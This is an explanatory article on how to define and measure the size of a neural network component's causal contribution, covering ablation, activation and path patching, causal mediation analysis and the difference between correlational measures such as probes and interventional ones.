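# Mechanistic effect size: measuring how much a component contributes to a model's behaviour

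## Effect sizes, model components and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Much of the work is localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually show that a part matters by interfering with it and watching the output change. Two parts can both matter even though one produces nearly all of the behaviour and the other barely changes it, and anyone who wants to edit a model or predict how it will act needs to know which is which. "Mechanistic effect size" is a name for how much a component contributes to what the model does. A component is any part of the network whose effect someone measures, from one neuron to a large set of connections.

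"Mechanistic effect size" has no agreed definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, and they propose an "intervention effect", roughly the change in a performance score when someone overwrites a component's activity. They also concede that their metrics are "not uniquely correct". Statisticians have argued over effect sizes for much longer, and much of their work applies here.

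### Effect size in statistics

An effect size is a number for the magnitude of something, often with its direction. The simplest kind is a raw difference. Suppose that patients on a drug end a trial with blood pressure 6 units lower than patients on a placebo: the raw effect is 6 units. A standardised effect divides that difference by a standard deviation. The best-known version is Cohen's *d*, after the statistician Jacob Cohen:

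$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two group means, and $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both groups. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 12, the drug's *d* is 0.5. Standardising helps when the units have no meaning in themselves, as with a score on a personality test, or when combining studies that used different scales. A task force of psychologists advised in 1999 that the raw difference is usually better when the units are meaningful. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but warned that these words are relative to the field and the method.

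The choice of $s$ can change *d* considerably. Experiments on networks usually run each input twice, with and without the intervention, so $s$ could be the spread of scores across inputs or the spread of the before-and-after differences. If the paired scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.9, the spread of the differences is less than half the spread of the scores, and using it raises a *d* of 0.5 to 1.1.

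Statistical significance concerns how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With $n$ subjects in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is $d\sqrt{n/2}$. For a very small effect of $d = 0.05$, a hundred subjects per group give a statistic of about 0.35, far below the conventional threshold of roughly 2, while ten thousand per group give about 3.5, well above it. Researchers who study networks can often run thousands of prompts easily, so even very small effects can reach significance, and magnitude is more informative.

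A small effect size can still describe an important effect. In 1985 the psychologist Robert Abelson estimated that a baseball player's skill explains about 0.003, or a third of one per cent, of the variance in success in a single turn at bat, although nobody in baseball thinks batting skill is trivial. Simple arithmetic reproduces this result, known as Abelson's paradox. Suppose that players' true batting averages centre on 0.270 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the variance in skill is 0.000625. A single turn at bat, scored as hit or no hit, has a variance of 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, nearly all of it luck. The ratio of the two is about 0.003. But skill affects every turn, while most of the luck averages out over 500 turns, so on the same assumptions skill explains about 61 per cent of the variance in season averages. Similarly, a network component that very slightly shifts the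 choice of each next word could have a negligible effect on one word but matter a good deal over a long text.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At every position in the text it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. As Barez and colleagues write it out, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the layers have added so far:

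$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

This additive form makes it natural to speak of a part's contribution, but the contributions are not independent, because later parts take as input what earlier parts have added.

The two terms in the sum come from the two kinds of block in a layer. An attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions in the text, then copies a transformed version of their contents to the current position, so heads move information between positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. The units in that larger space are the neurons. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in many of the standard experiments, has 12 layers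 with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The activation of any of these parts is its value on a particular input.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts these into probabilities. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, a software library that exposes models' activations, gives an example. In its prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John then hands over some milk, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, or probabilities of 70 and 4.5 per cent. The difference between two logits is a raw effect in meaningful units, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Here the difference is 2.74, which makes "Mary" about fifteen times as likely as "John".

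### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, so researchers have turned to features as units of analysis. These are directions or subspaces in the activations that they take to represent a single property. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it predicts the property and changing it influences the model's behaviour. They also caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model encodes refusal, so the effect of removing it should be attributed to that direction, not to refusal in general.

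Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation vector $h$ as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary $D$, so $h \approx Dz$, where most of the weights $z$ are zero. In the original design, training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the weights. The second penalty keeps $z$ sparse, but it also shrinks the weights of features that are clearly present. Since removing a feature means subtracting its weight times its direction, this shrinkage can make the feature's measured effect too small. Several later designs try to avoid the shrinkage.

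A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits, which consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. It includes 1.1 per cent of the model's pairs of attention head and token position.

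### A patching experiment, step by step

This circuit performs indirect object identification. The model should pick whichever of two names occurs only once, so it should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, with the rest spread over all other continuations, including words such as "the" and "them". This is one reason why the logit difference isolates the choice between the names better than the probability does.

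Ablation, the crudest way to test a component, replaces its activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. In TransformerLens' *Main Demo Notebook*, setting one first-layer head's values to zero raises the model's prediction error on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. This rise of 1.45 may reflect the loss of several jobs the head was doing at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns a place and that the place is the Colosseum, and ablation can disturb all of these together. Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run on a second prompt that differs in one chosen respect.

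On the indirect object task the procedure goes like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer. Both need the same number of tokens, so that positions line up.
2. Fix the output measure. Here it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", on both prompts.
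3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. With "shops" in place of "store", TransformerLens reports a logit difference of 3.337.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The same source gives 3.202 in favour of "John", which is −3.202 on the scale just fixed. The gap between the two runs is 6.539.
5. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value, for instance the residual stream at the second mention of a name, just before layer 5. Let everything downstream compute as usual.
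6. Take the new logit difference, subtract the corrupted score and divide by the gap. A result of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely. A patched run that scored 0.07 would have closed half the gap.
7. Repeat for every layer and position, or for every head.

The *Main Demo Notebook* runs this sweep on a nearly identical pair of sentences, patching the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the repeated name matters, because that is the only token that differs. The information stays there until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This fits the circuit of Wang and colleagues, in which one class of heads collects information at the repeated name and uses it at the end of the sentence to suppress that name.

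A high score in such a sweep means only that the component carries the difference between these two prompts. The correct next word is a name in both prompts, so the parts that make the model predict a name rather than a verb behave alike in both runs and score near zero, however much the task depends on them. Other corruptions isolate different information. Heimersheim and Nanda note that swapping the two names throughout the sentence changes which name is correct but keeps the correct name in second position, so the swap traces which name is the indirect object but not its position. They recommend changing all the names to find and confirm every relevant part.

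### What a definition has to fix

Another researcher could have made different choices at nearly every step of that experiment and reported a different number. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three such choices that researchers often leave implicit: the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. A full definition of mechanistic effect size must specify a few more.

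A report of a mechanistic effect size has to specify the exact component, the reference value and the output measure. An attention head at one position is a different component from the same head at all positions, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that researchers must also verify which internal quantity their code sets to zero before they interpret the result. The reference value may be zero, an average or an activation from another prompt. The output measure need not be the model's final behaviour. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model, measures the effect of deleting one SAE feature by the change in other features further downstream.

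That study expresses each change as Cohen's *d* and keeps those above 0.5 that are also sufficiently consistent, which leaves 1,393,850 links between features. The cut-off is Cohen's threshold for a "medium" effect, a convention from behavioural science with no obvious meaning inside a network. The choice of scale can also reverse a finding. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares the rarest-firing features of an SAE with matched features from a random dictionary. Deleting the SAE's features moved the model's output less than deleting the random ones, with an estimated ratio of 0.683. When the same effects were divided by the size of the disturbance that each deletion caused, the SAE's features had the stronger effect, with a ratio of 1.687.

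Effect size also depends on the inputs. Across the eight name sentences in the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, the intact model's logit difference ranges from 1.720 to 5.767. Removing a component that always adds one unit would therefore reduce the score by more than half on one sentence and by about a sixth on another. Heimersheim and Nanda hold that a patching result supports no claim about behaviour outside the prompts used.

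Finally, a reported effect size depends on the estimator, the procedure that turns a limited number of runs into one figure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a published circuit as a joint product of the model and the estimation pipeline, and notes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty. Selection can also inflate effect sizes. If a researcher scans 144 heads and reports the five largest effects from the same prompts used to pick them, the figures will tend to be too high because chance helped to pick those heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* therefore tests its five chosen heads on prompts not used to choose them, and compares them with randomly drawn heads on those same prompts. The chosen heads still had a clearly larger average effect.

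## What it means for a component to have an effect of a given size

The choices behind a reported effect fit into one formula. Let $m(x)$ be the output measure when the intact model runs on input $x$, and let $m(x; S \leftarrow r)$ be the same measure when component $S$ takes the reference value $r$ in place of its own activation. Over a stated set of inputs $D$, the effect of $S$ is

$$\text{Effect}(S, r, m, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(x) - m(x; S \leftarrow r)\,\big]$$

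Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, which for a finite list of prompts is the ordinary average. A positive effect means the component raises the output measure on these inputs. The reference value can differ between inputs, as it does when it comes from each prompt's corrupted partner.

Suppose an invented model has to choose between two names on five prompts. Its logit difference averages 4.0 on the clean runs. When a researcher overwrites attention head A with its activation from the corrupted prompts, the average drops to 2.5. The drops on the five prompts are 2.5, 0.5, 3.0, 0.0 and 1.5, so the effect of head A is their mean, 1.5. A drop of 1.5 divides the ratio between the two names' probabilities by about 4.5.

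### The quantity and its estimate

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the causal inference term "estimand" for the precise quantity that a method targets, which it distinguishes from the estimator that approximates it. If $D$ consists of exactly those five prompts, 1.5 is the estimand, because the network always gives the same output for the same prompt. If $D$ is every sentence of that type, 1.5 is an estimate from a sample of five, and more prompts would improve it. But more prompts will not reconcile the results of two researchers who filled in the formula differently, because they are estimating different quantities.

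A component's effect size depends on the inputs. Suppose the three prompts with the largest drops mention the names in one order and the other two mention them in the opposite order. Head A then has an effect of 2.33 on the first type of sentence and 0.25 on the second, and both figures are correct. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) therefore includes the dataset in its definition of a behaviour.

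Changing the reference value also changes what the effect size measures. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines whether models use a particular cue when they explain their own answers. Patching in an activation from any other run might disturb the explanation, whatever cue that run contained. The study therefore patches from two donor runs, one with the true cue and one with an altered cue, and splits the effect into a generic part that both donors produce and a part that depends on the cue. If patching head A from a donor with the same cue lowered the score by 0.4, only 1.1 of the head's effect of 1.5 would be specific to the cue.

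The size of an effect also depends on the output measure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sometimes score the model only by its loss on the true next token, which depends on the probability of that token alone. A component that only moves probability between wrong tokens has no effect by this measure, but it would have one if they compared the full distributions. Changing the component also changes the quantity being measured. For example, the effect of a pair of heads is generally not the sum of their individual effects, because what one head contributes can depend on the other.

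The formula also keeps the sign of each difference, so positive and negative effects cancel. This can be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Some parts of the model will favour an animal because its name is common. If the dataset also asks which animal is smaller, these contributions cancel on average, which leaves the parts that store facts about animals. But cancellation can also hide large effects. A head with effects of 2.5, −2.5, 3.0, −3.0 and 0.0 has a mean effect of zero, while its mean absolute effect is 2.2. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead averages the share of the gap that each patch closes, after setting any value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, so a patch that widens the gap counts the same as one that leaves it unchanged.

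### Removal and restoration

The researcher can also run the experiment on head A in reverse. On the corrupted prompts the logit difference averages −2.0, so the other name has the higher logit on average. If the researcher puts head A's clean activation into those runs, the average rises to −1.4. The removal effect of head A is 1.5 and its restoration effect is 0.6, out of a gap of 6.0 between clean and corrupted runs.

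| Average logit difference | Head A has its clean activation | Head A has its corrupted activation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The two effects differ because everything that does not depend on head A has its clean value in the removal run and its corrupted value in the restoration run. A component that works only in combination with another, or whose job another component can do, can have a large effect in one run and almost none in the other.

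Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures noising and denoising. They explain that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. "Necessary" and "sufficient" suit all-or-nothing outcomes better than graded ones. Without head A, the invented model still favours the right name by 2.5, so the head is not strictly necessary. It is not sufficient either, because restoring it leaves the model favouring the wrong name by 1.4. The two effect sizes are better read as evidence about how necessary and how sufficient the head is.

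A component can also have a large restoration effect because of computation done earlier in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Restoring the head alone has no effect, since the word "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone fully restores the behaviour, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps in the clean run.

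Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly. They replace the activations of all components outside $S$ with reference values, then divide the resulting performance by the intact model's performance. In an ordinary restoration run, later components recompute their outputs and can respond to the restored head. If head A worked mainly by passing information to later heads, it could have a sizeable restoration effect but very little sufficiency by their definition.

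Published studies differ in which direction they measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* defines a component's effect by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, but notes that ACDC and EAP, two automated methods for finding circuits, commonly measure restoration. Readers comparing effect sizes across studies should check the direction first.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

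Removal and restoration are both examples of an indirect effect, a concept older than research on language models. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator.

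Let $Y$ be the outcome, $Z$ the mediator, $x^*$ the starting condition (no drug) and $x$ the new condition (drug). Write $Z_x$ for the amount of aspirin that a patient would take under $x$. Pearl defines three effects:

$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}[Y_x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{Natural direct} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{Natural indirect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

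For the direct effect, every patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, no patient gets the drug, but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

"Natural" here means that the mediator takes a value it would have reached by itself in one of the two conditions. A controlled direct effect fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect at a full dose of aspirin is not zero. An indirect effect has no controlled version, because no fixed dose of aspirin can stop the drug from acting directly. Patching a head with its activation from a partner prompt follows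 the natural definition. Setting the head's activation to zero is more like fixing the dose, and the model might never produce that value itself.

In the invented example, the prompt corresponds to the drug, head A to the aspirin and the logit difference to the outcome. Moving from the clean prompt to the corrupted one has a total effect of −6.0. The indirect effect through head A is 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, which is the removal effect with its sign reversed. The direct effect is −1.4 − 4.0 = −5.4. The indirect and direct effects add up to −6.9, which is 0.9 larger in magnitude than the total effect.

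Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change goes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and its indirect effect is the restoration effect, 0.6. This gives the correct total, −5.4 − 0.6 = −6.0. So the overshoot of 0.9 equals the removal effect minus the restoration effect, and it measures the interaction between head A and the rest of the model. In a linear model, the overshoot would be zero, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

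### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a network under any intervention, whereas medical trials are limited because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Their experiment was about occupational stereotypes. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron's activation to the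 value it has with "man".

The total effect in GPT-2 small averaged 112.3 over 2,873 sentences about occupations, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights. The total effect in GPT-2 small was 0.25 on a second dataset, where the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Vig and colleagues caution that the datasets are too different to compare the magnitudes directly.

They studied attention heads on this second dataset by replacing the weights that each head assigns to earlier words. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 well-chosen heads matched the effect of changing all 144. Across the versions of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7 to 11.3 per cent.

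Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, their separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically. Part of this gap could come from measuring effects as proportional changes. Small changes that each multiply the ratio of probabilities compound, so many small effects summing to 4.0 would produce a joint effect of about 54 ($e^4 - 1$) even if no neuron influenced another. But in GPT-2 large, the same calculation gives about 7 and the measured joint effect was 97, so compounding is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This check is rough because the effects are averages over sentences with very uneven effects. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held up under other measures of bias.

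For the heads, the direct and indirect effects approximately added up to the total. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a nonlinear model, and they state that it requires changing the mediator to shift the score by the same amount in the original and edited sentences. This is the same as requiring removal and restoration effects to be equal.

### Isolating one route with path patching

"Direct effect" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In Pearl's mediation analysis, it is the part of the prompt's influence that bypasses head A. It can also mean the part of head A's own influence that reaches the output without passing through later heads. Replacing the head's activation cannot isolate this part, because the change spreads to everything downstream.

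Path patching can, because it changes what one component passes to another while every other route keeps its original value. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their work on indirect object identification, to measure how one head influences particular later heads or the logits. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes through a network. They illustrate the method with a two-layer model whose layers compute functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ and add the results to a running total, as a transformer does. They write out the output so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input:

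$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies are equal. To patch one route, the researcher changes only its copy. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input, and the input is 1 in the original run and 0 in the other run. The original output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output to 6, so the route through both layers has an effect of 6. Setting only $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to 10, so the first layer's direct route to the output has an effect of 2. Replacing the first layer's output everywhere lowers it to 4, an effect of 8, which is exactly the sum of the two routes' effects because both functions are linear.

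Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where only path patching can tell two mechanisms apart. In one, component A affects the output through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or partly cancels it. Ordinary patching gives the same results for both, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

Path patching can also test a claim about which routes matter. The researcher patches every route that is unimportant under the claim and measures how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the average size of this change the average unexplained effect. They divide it by the change from patching every route, then subtract the result from 1 to get the proportion explained. By default they ignore the sign of each change, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel.

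They applied this measure to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". In the standard explanation, an early head marks each token with the token before it, and a later "induction head" uses these marks to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed. This mechanism was present in a small two-layer model, but keeping only its routes accounted for 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the loss. A revised explanation accounted for 48.6 per cent, mainly because it added routes by which first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position.

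### Causal strength in bits

All of these effects depend on a contrast between two particular conditions. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, wanted a measure that treats all values of a cause alike. They work with causal graphs, in which an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ directly influences $Y$, and they ask how strong an arrow is. They propose five postulates:

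- If some arrows have zero strength, the graph without them must still be consistent with the statistical dependencies in the data.
- If $X$ is the only cause of $Y$ and nothing else links them, the strength of the arrow equals their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.
- The strength depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed together.
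- The strength is at least as large as the information that $X$ and $Y$ share once the other direct causes of $Y$ are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. To compute it, they cut the arrow and feed the open end with random values of $X$, drawn according to how often each value normally occurs. With $Z$ standing for the other causes of $Y$, the strength is

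$$C_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

The numerator is the probability of the outcome with the arrow intact, and the denominator is its probability after the cut. In the example, $X$ is vaccination, $Y$ is infection and $Z$ is age. Older people are more likely to ask for the vaccine, and it is more likely to fail for them. Cutting the arrow corresponds to handing out the same number of vaccines at random. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change who gets infected.

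For head A, $Y$ could be the next token, $X$ the head's activation and $Z$ the prompt. The researcher would run each prompt many times, replacing head A's activation with its activations from other randomly chosen prompts, then average the resulting next-token probabilities and compare this average with the intact model's probabilities. The result would be in bits and never negative. If only two answers are possible and cutting the arrow lowers the logit difference on a prompt from 4.0 to 2.5, the strength on that prompt is about 0.05 bits. If cutting the arrow instead raises the logit difference from 2.5 to 4.0, the strength is about 0.08 bits, even though the head was harming the model's answer.

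Janzing and colleagues criticise average causal effects, the family that includes mean removal effects, for missing some influences completely. Suppose that $X$ and $Z$ are independent coin flips and that $Y$ is 1 exactly when they differ. Switching $X$ always flips $Y$, but the average of $Y$ stays at one half, so the average effect is zero. Their measure gives the influence of $X$ on $Y$ a strength of 1 bit. However, strengths under this measure are not additive. If a receiver takes a majority vote over several copies of a message, cutting one copy has zero strength, but cutting all of them has a strength of 1 bit.

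*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) criticises both arrow strength and Pearl's indirect effects for not distinguishing information that a node generates from information that it inherits and passes on. In a network, counting only the information a node generates would leave little to measure, because a head adds no randomness and its activation derives entirely from the prompt and the fixed weights.

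The definitions therefore have different strengths:

| Desirable property | Mean removal or restoration effect | Average unexplained effect | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows whether the component helps or harms | Yes | No | No |
| A zero rules out changes on individual prompts | No | Yes, for changes that the output measure registers | Not quite: different replacements can average out |
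| If a set scores zero, so does each member | No | No | Yes |
| Separate effects add up to the joint effect | Only without interactions, as in a linear model | No | Only for arrows into different targets |

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they expect the right measure to depend on its purpose. Someone who plans to delete a head needs the signed effect of removing it, because the sign shows whether performance falls or rises. Absolute effects are safer for justifying leaving a head out of an explanation, because large positive and negative changes across prompts can average to zero.

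## How causal effect differs from correlation

Measuring a component's effect takes at least one extra run of the model. Researchers therefore often start by running the model normally, recording its activations and looking for components whose activity tracks the behaviour. A component can track the behaviour closely without having a large effect on it, and vice versa, but a strong association is easily mistaken for a large effect.

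### What correlational measures capture

The simplest measure is the correlation, across prompts, between a component's activation and the output metric. It captures how closely the two vary together, but not how much the component changes the output. If a neuron adds 0.01 to the logit difference per unit of activation and nothing else varies, the correlation is 1 even though the neuron has little effect.

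A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. High accuracy suggests that the property is decodable, meaning the activations contain enough information to recover it. But a flexible probe can learn arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels.

Selectivity, a measure borrowed from neuroscience, describes how strongly a unit prefers one class of input, such as pictures of dogs. An attention head uses its attention weights, the shares of its attention that go to each token, so they look more causal than the other measures. But a large weight adds almost nothing if the head transforms the token's contents to almost nothing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019 that weakened confidence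 in attention weights. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that produced identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high attention often had little impact, while removing those with low attention was sometimes catastrophic.

### A model with three components

Take an invented model whose input $z$ is +1 or −1, equally often. It has three components and one output:

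$$h_1 = z, \qquad h_2 = z, \qquad h_3 = 3, \qquad y = h_1 h_3$$

The output should have the same sign as the input, so the output measure is $z \times y$, which equals 3 on both inputs. Setting $h_1$ to zero makes $y$ zero, which lowers the measure by 3. Setting $h_2$ to zero changes nothing, because $y$ does not depend on it. Setting $h_3$ to zero also lowers the measure by 3.

| Component | Correlation with $y$ | Accuracy of a probe for $z$ | Cost of setting it to zero |
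|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| $h_3$ | undefined | 50% | 3 |

Data from normal runs can't separate the effects of $h_1$ and $h_2$ on $y$, because the two are equal on every input. A regression of $y$ on both fits perfectly with $3h_1$, $3h_2$, or any mixture whose weights add up to 3. A single intervention that changes one and not the other separates their effects. In this example the formula for $y$ also gives the answer, but the formula for a large network is far too long to read this way.

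The component $h_2$ contains information that nothing downstream uses. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can retain such information from earlier processing. $h_2$ still correlates with $y$ because the input causes both. In a language model, the prompt is a common cause of every activation and the output, so we should expect correlations between them throughout the model.

Correlation can't detect the contribution of a component that does the same thing on every prompt, such as $h_3$, however much the output depends on it. (The measured effect of $h_3$ also depends on the reference value, so replacing $h_3$ with its mean, 3, would show no effect.) Even if $h_3$ varied slightly, between 2.9 and 3.1, independently of $z$, its correlation with $y$ would be exactly zero, because $h_3$ sets only the size of $y$ and $z$ sets the sign.

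*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes measuring the mismatch as probe accuracy above chance minus the intervention effect, with both scaled from 0 to 1. This gives 0 for $h_1$, 1 for $h_2$ and −1 for $h_3$. A high score is a convenient sign of information that the model doesn't use, but a component with no information and no effect would get 0, the same as $h_1$.

### Selective units in image classifiers

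An early test of this kind concerned selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed an index for each unit of several image classifiers:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then set units to zero and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's loss on test images. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

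*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects to using overall accuracy as the output measure. Overall accuracy averages over classes, so in a task with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit whose removal wiped out accuracy on one class would lower the overall figure by at most 0.1 percentage points. When each class was scored separately, removing a single unit tended to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and a unit's selectivity predicted reasonably well how much it mattered to a particular class. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned overall accuracy.

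*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that removing single units can mislead when other units are redundant with them, and that it cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To test the second point, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. This is causal evidence about selectivity as a property of whole networks, but it does not measure how much one selective unit contributes to a network that has it.

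### Information that the model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, uses the grammatical information that probes can extract from it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

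BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94 per cent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | BERT without the property | BERT without as many random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
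| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are like $h_2$ in that a probe can decode them, beating guessing by about 25 points, but deleting them did not hurt BERT. Fine-grained parts of speech are decodable and also matter, since deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. The 87-point drop from deleting grammatical relations is much less informative than its size suggests, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting as many random ones did nearly as much damage.

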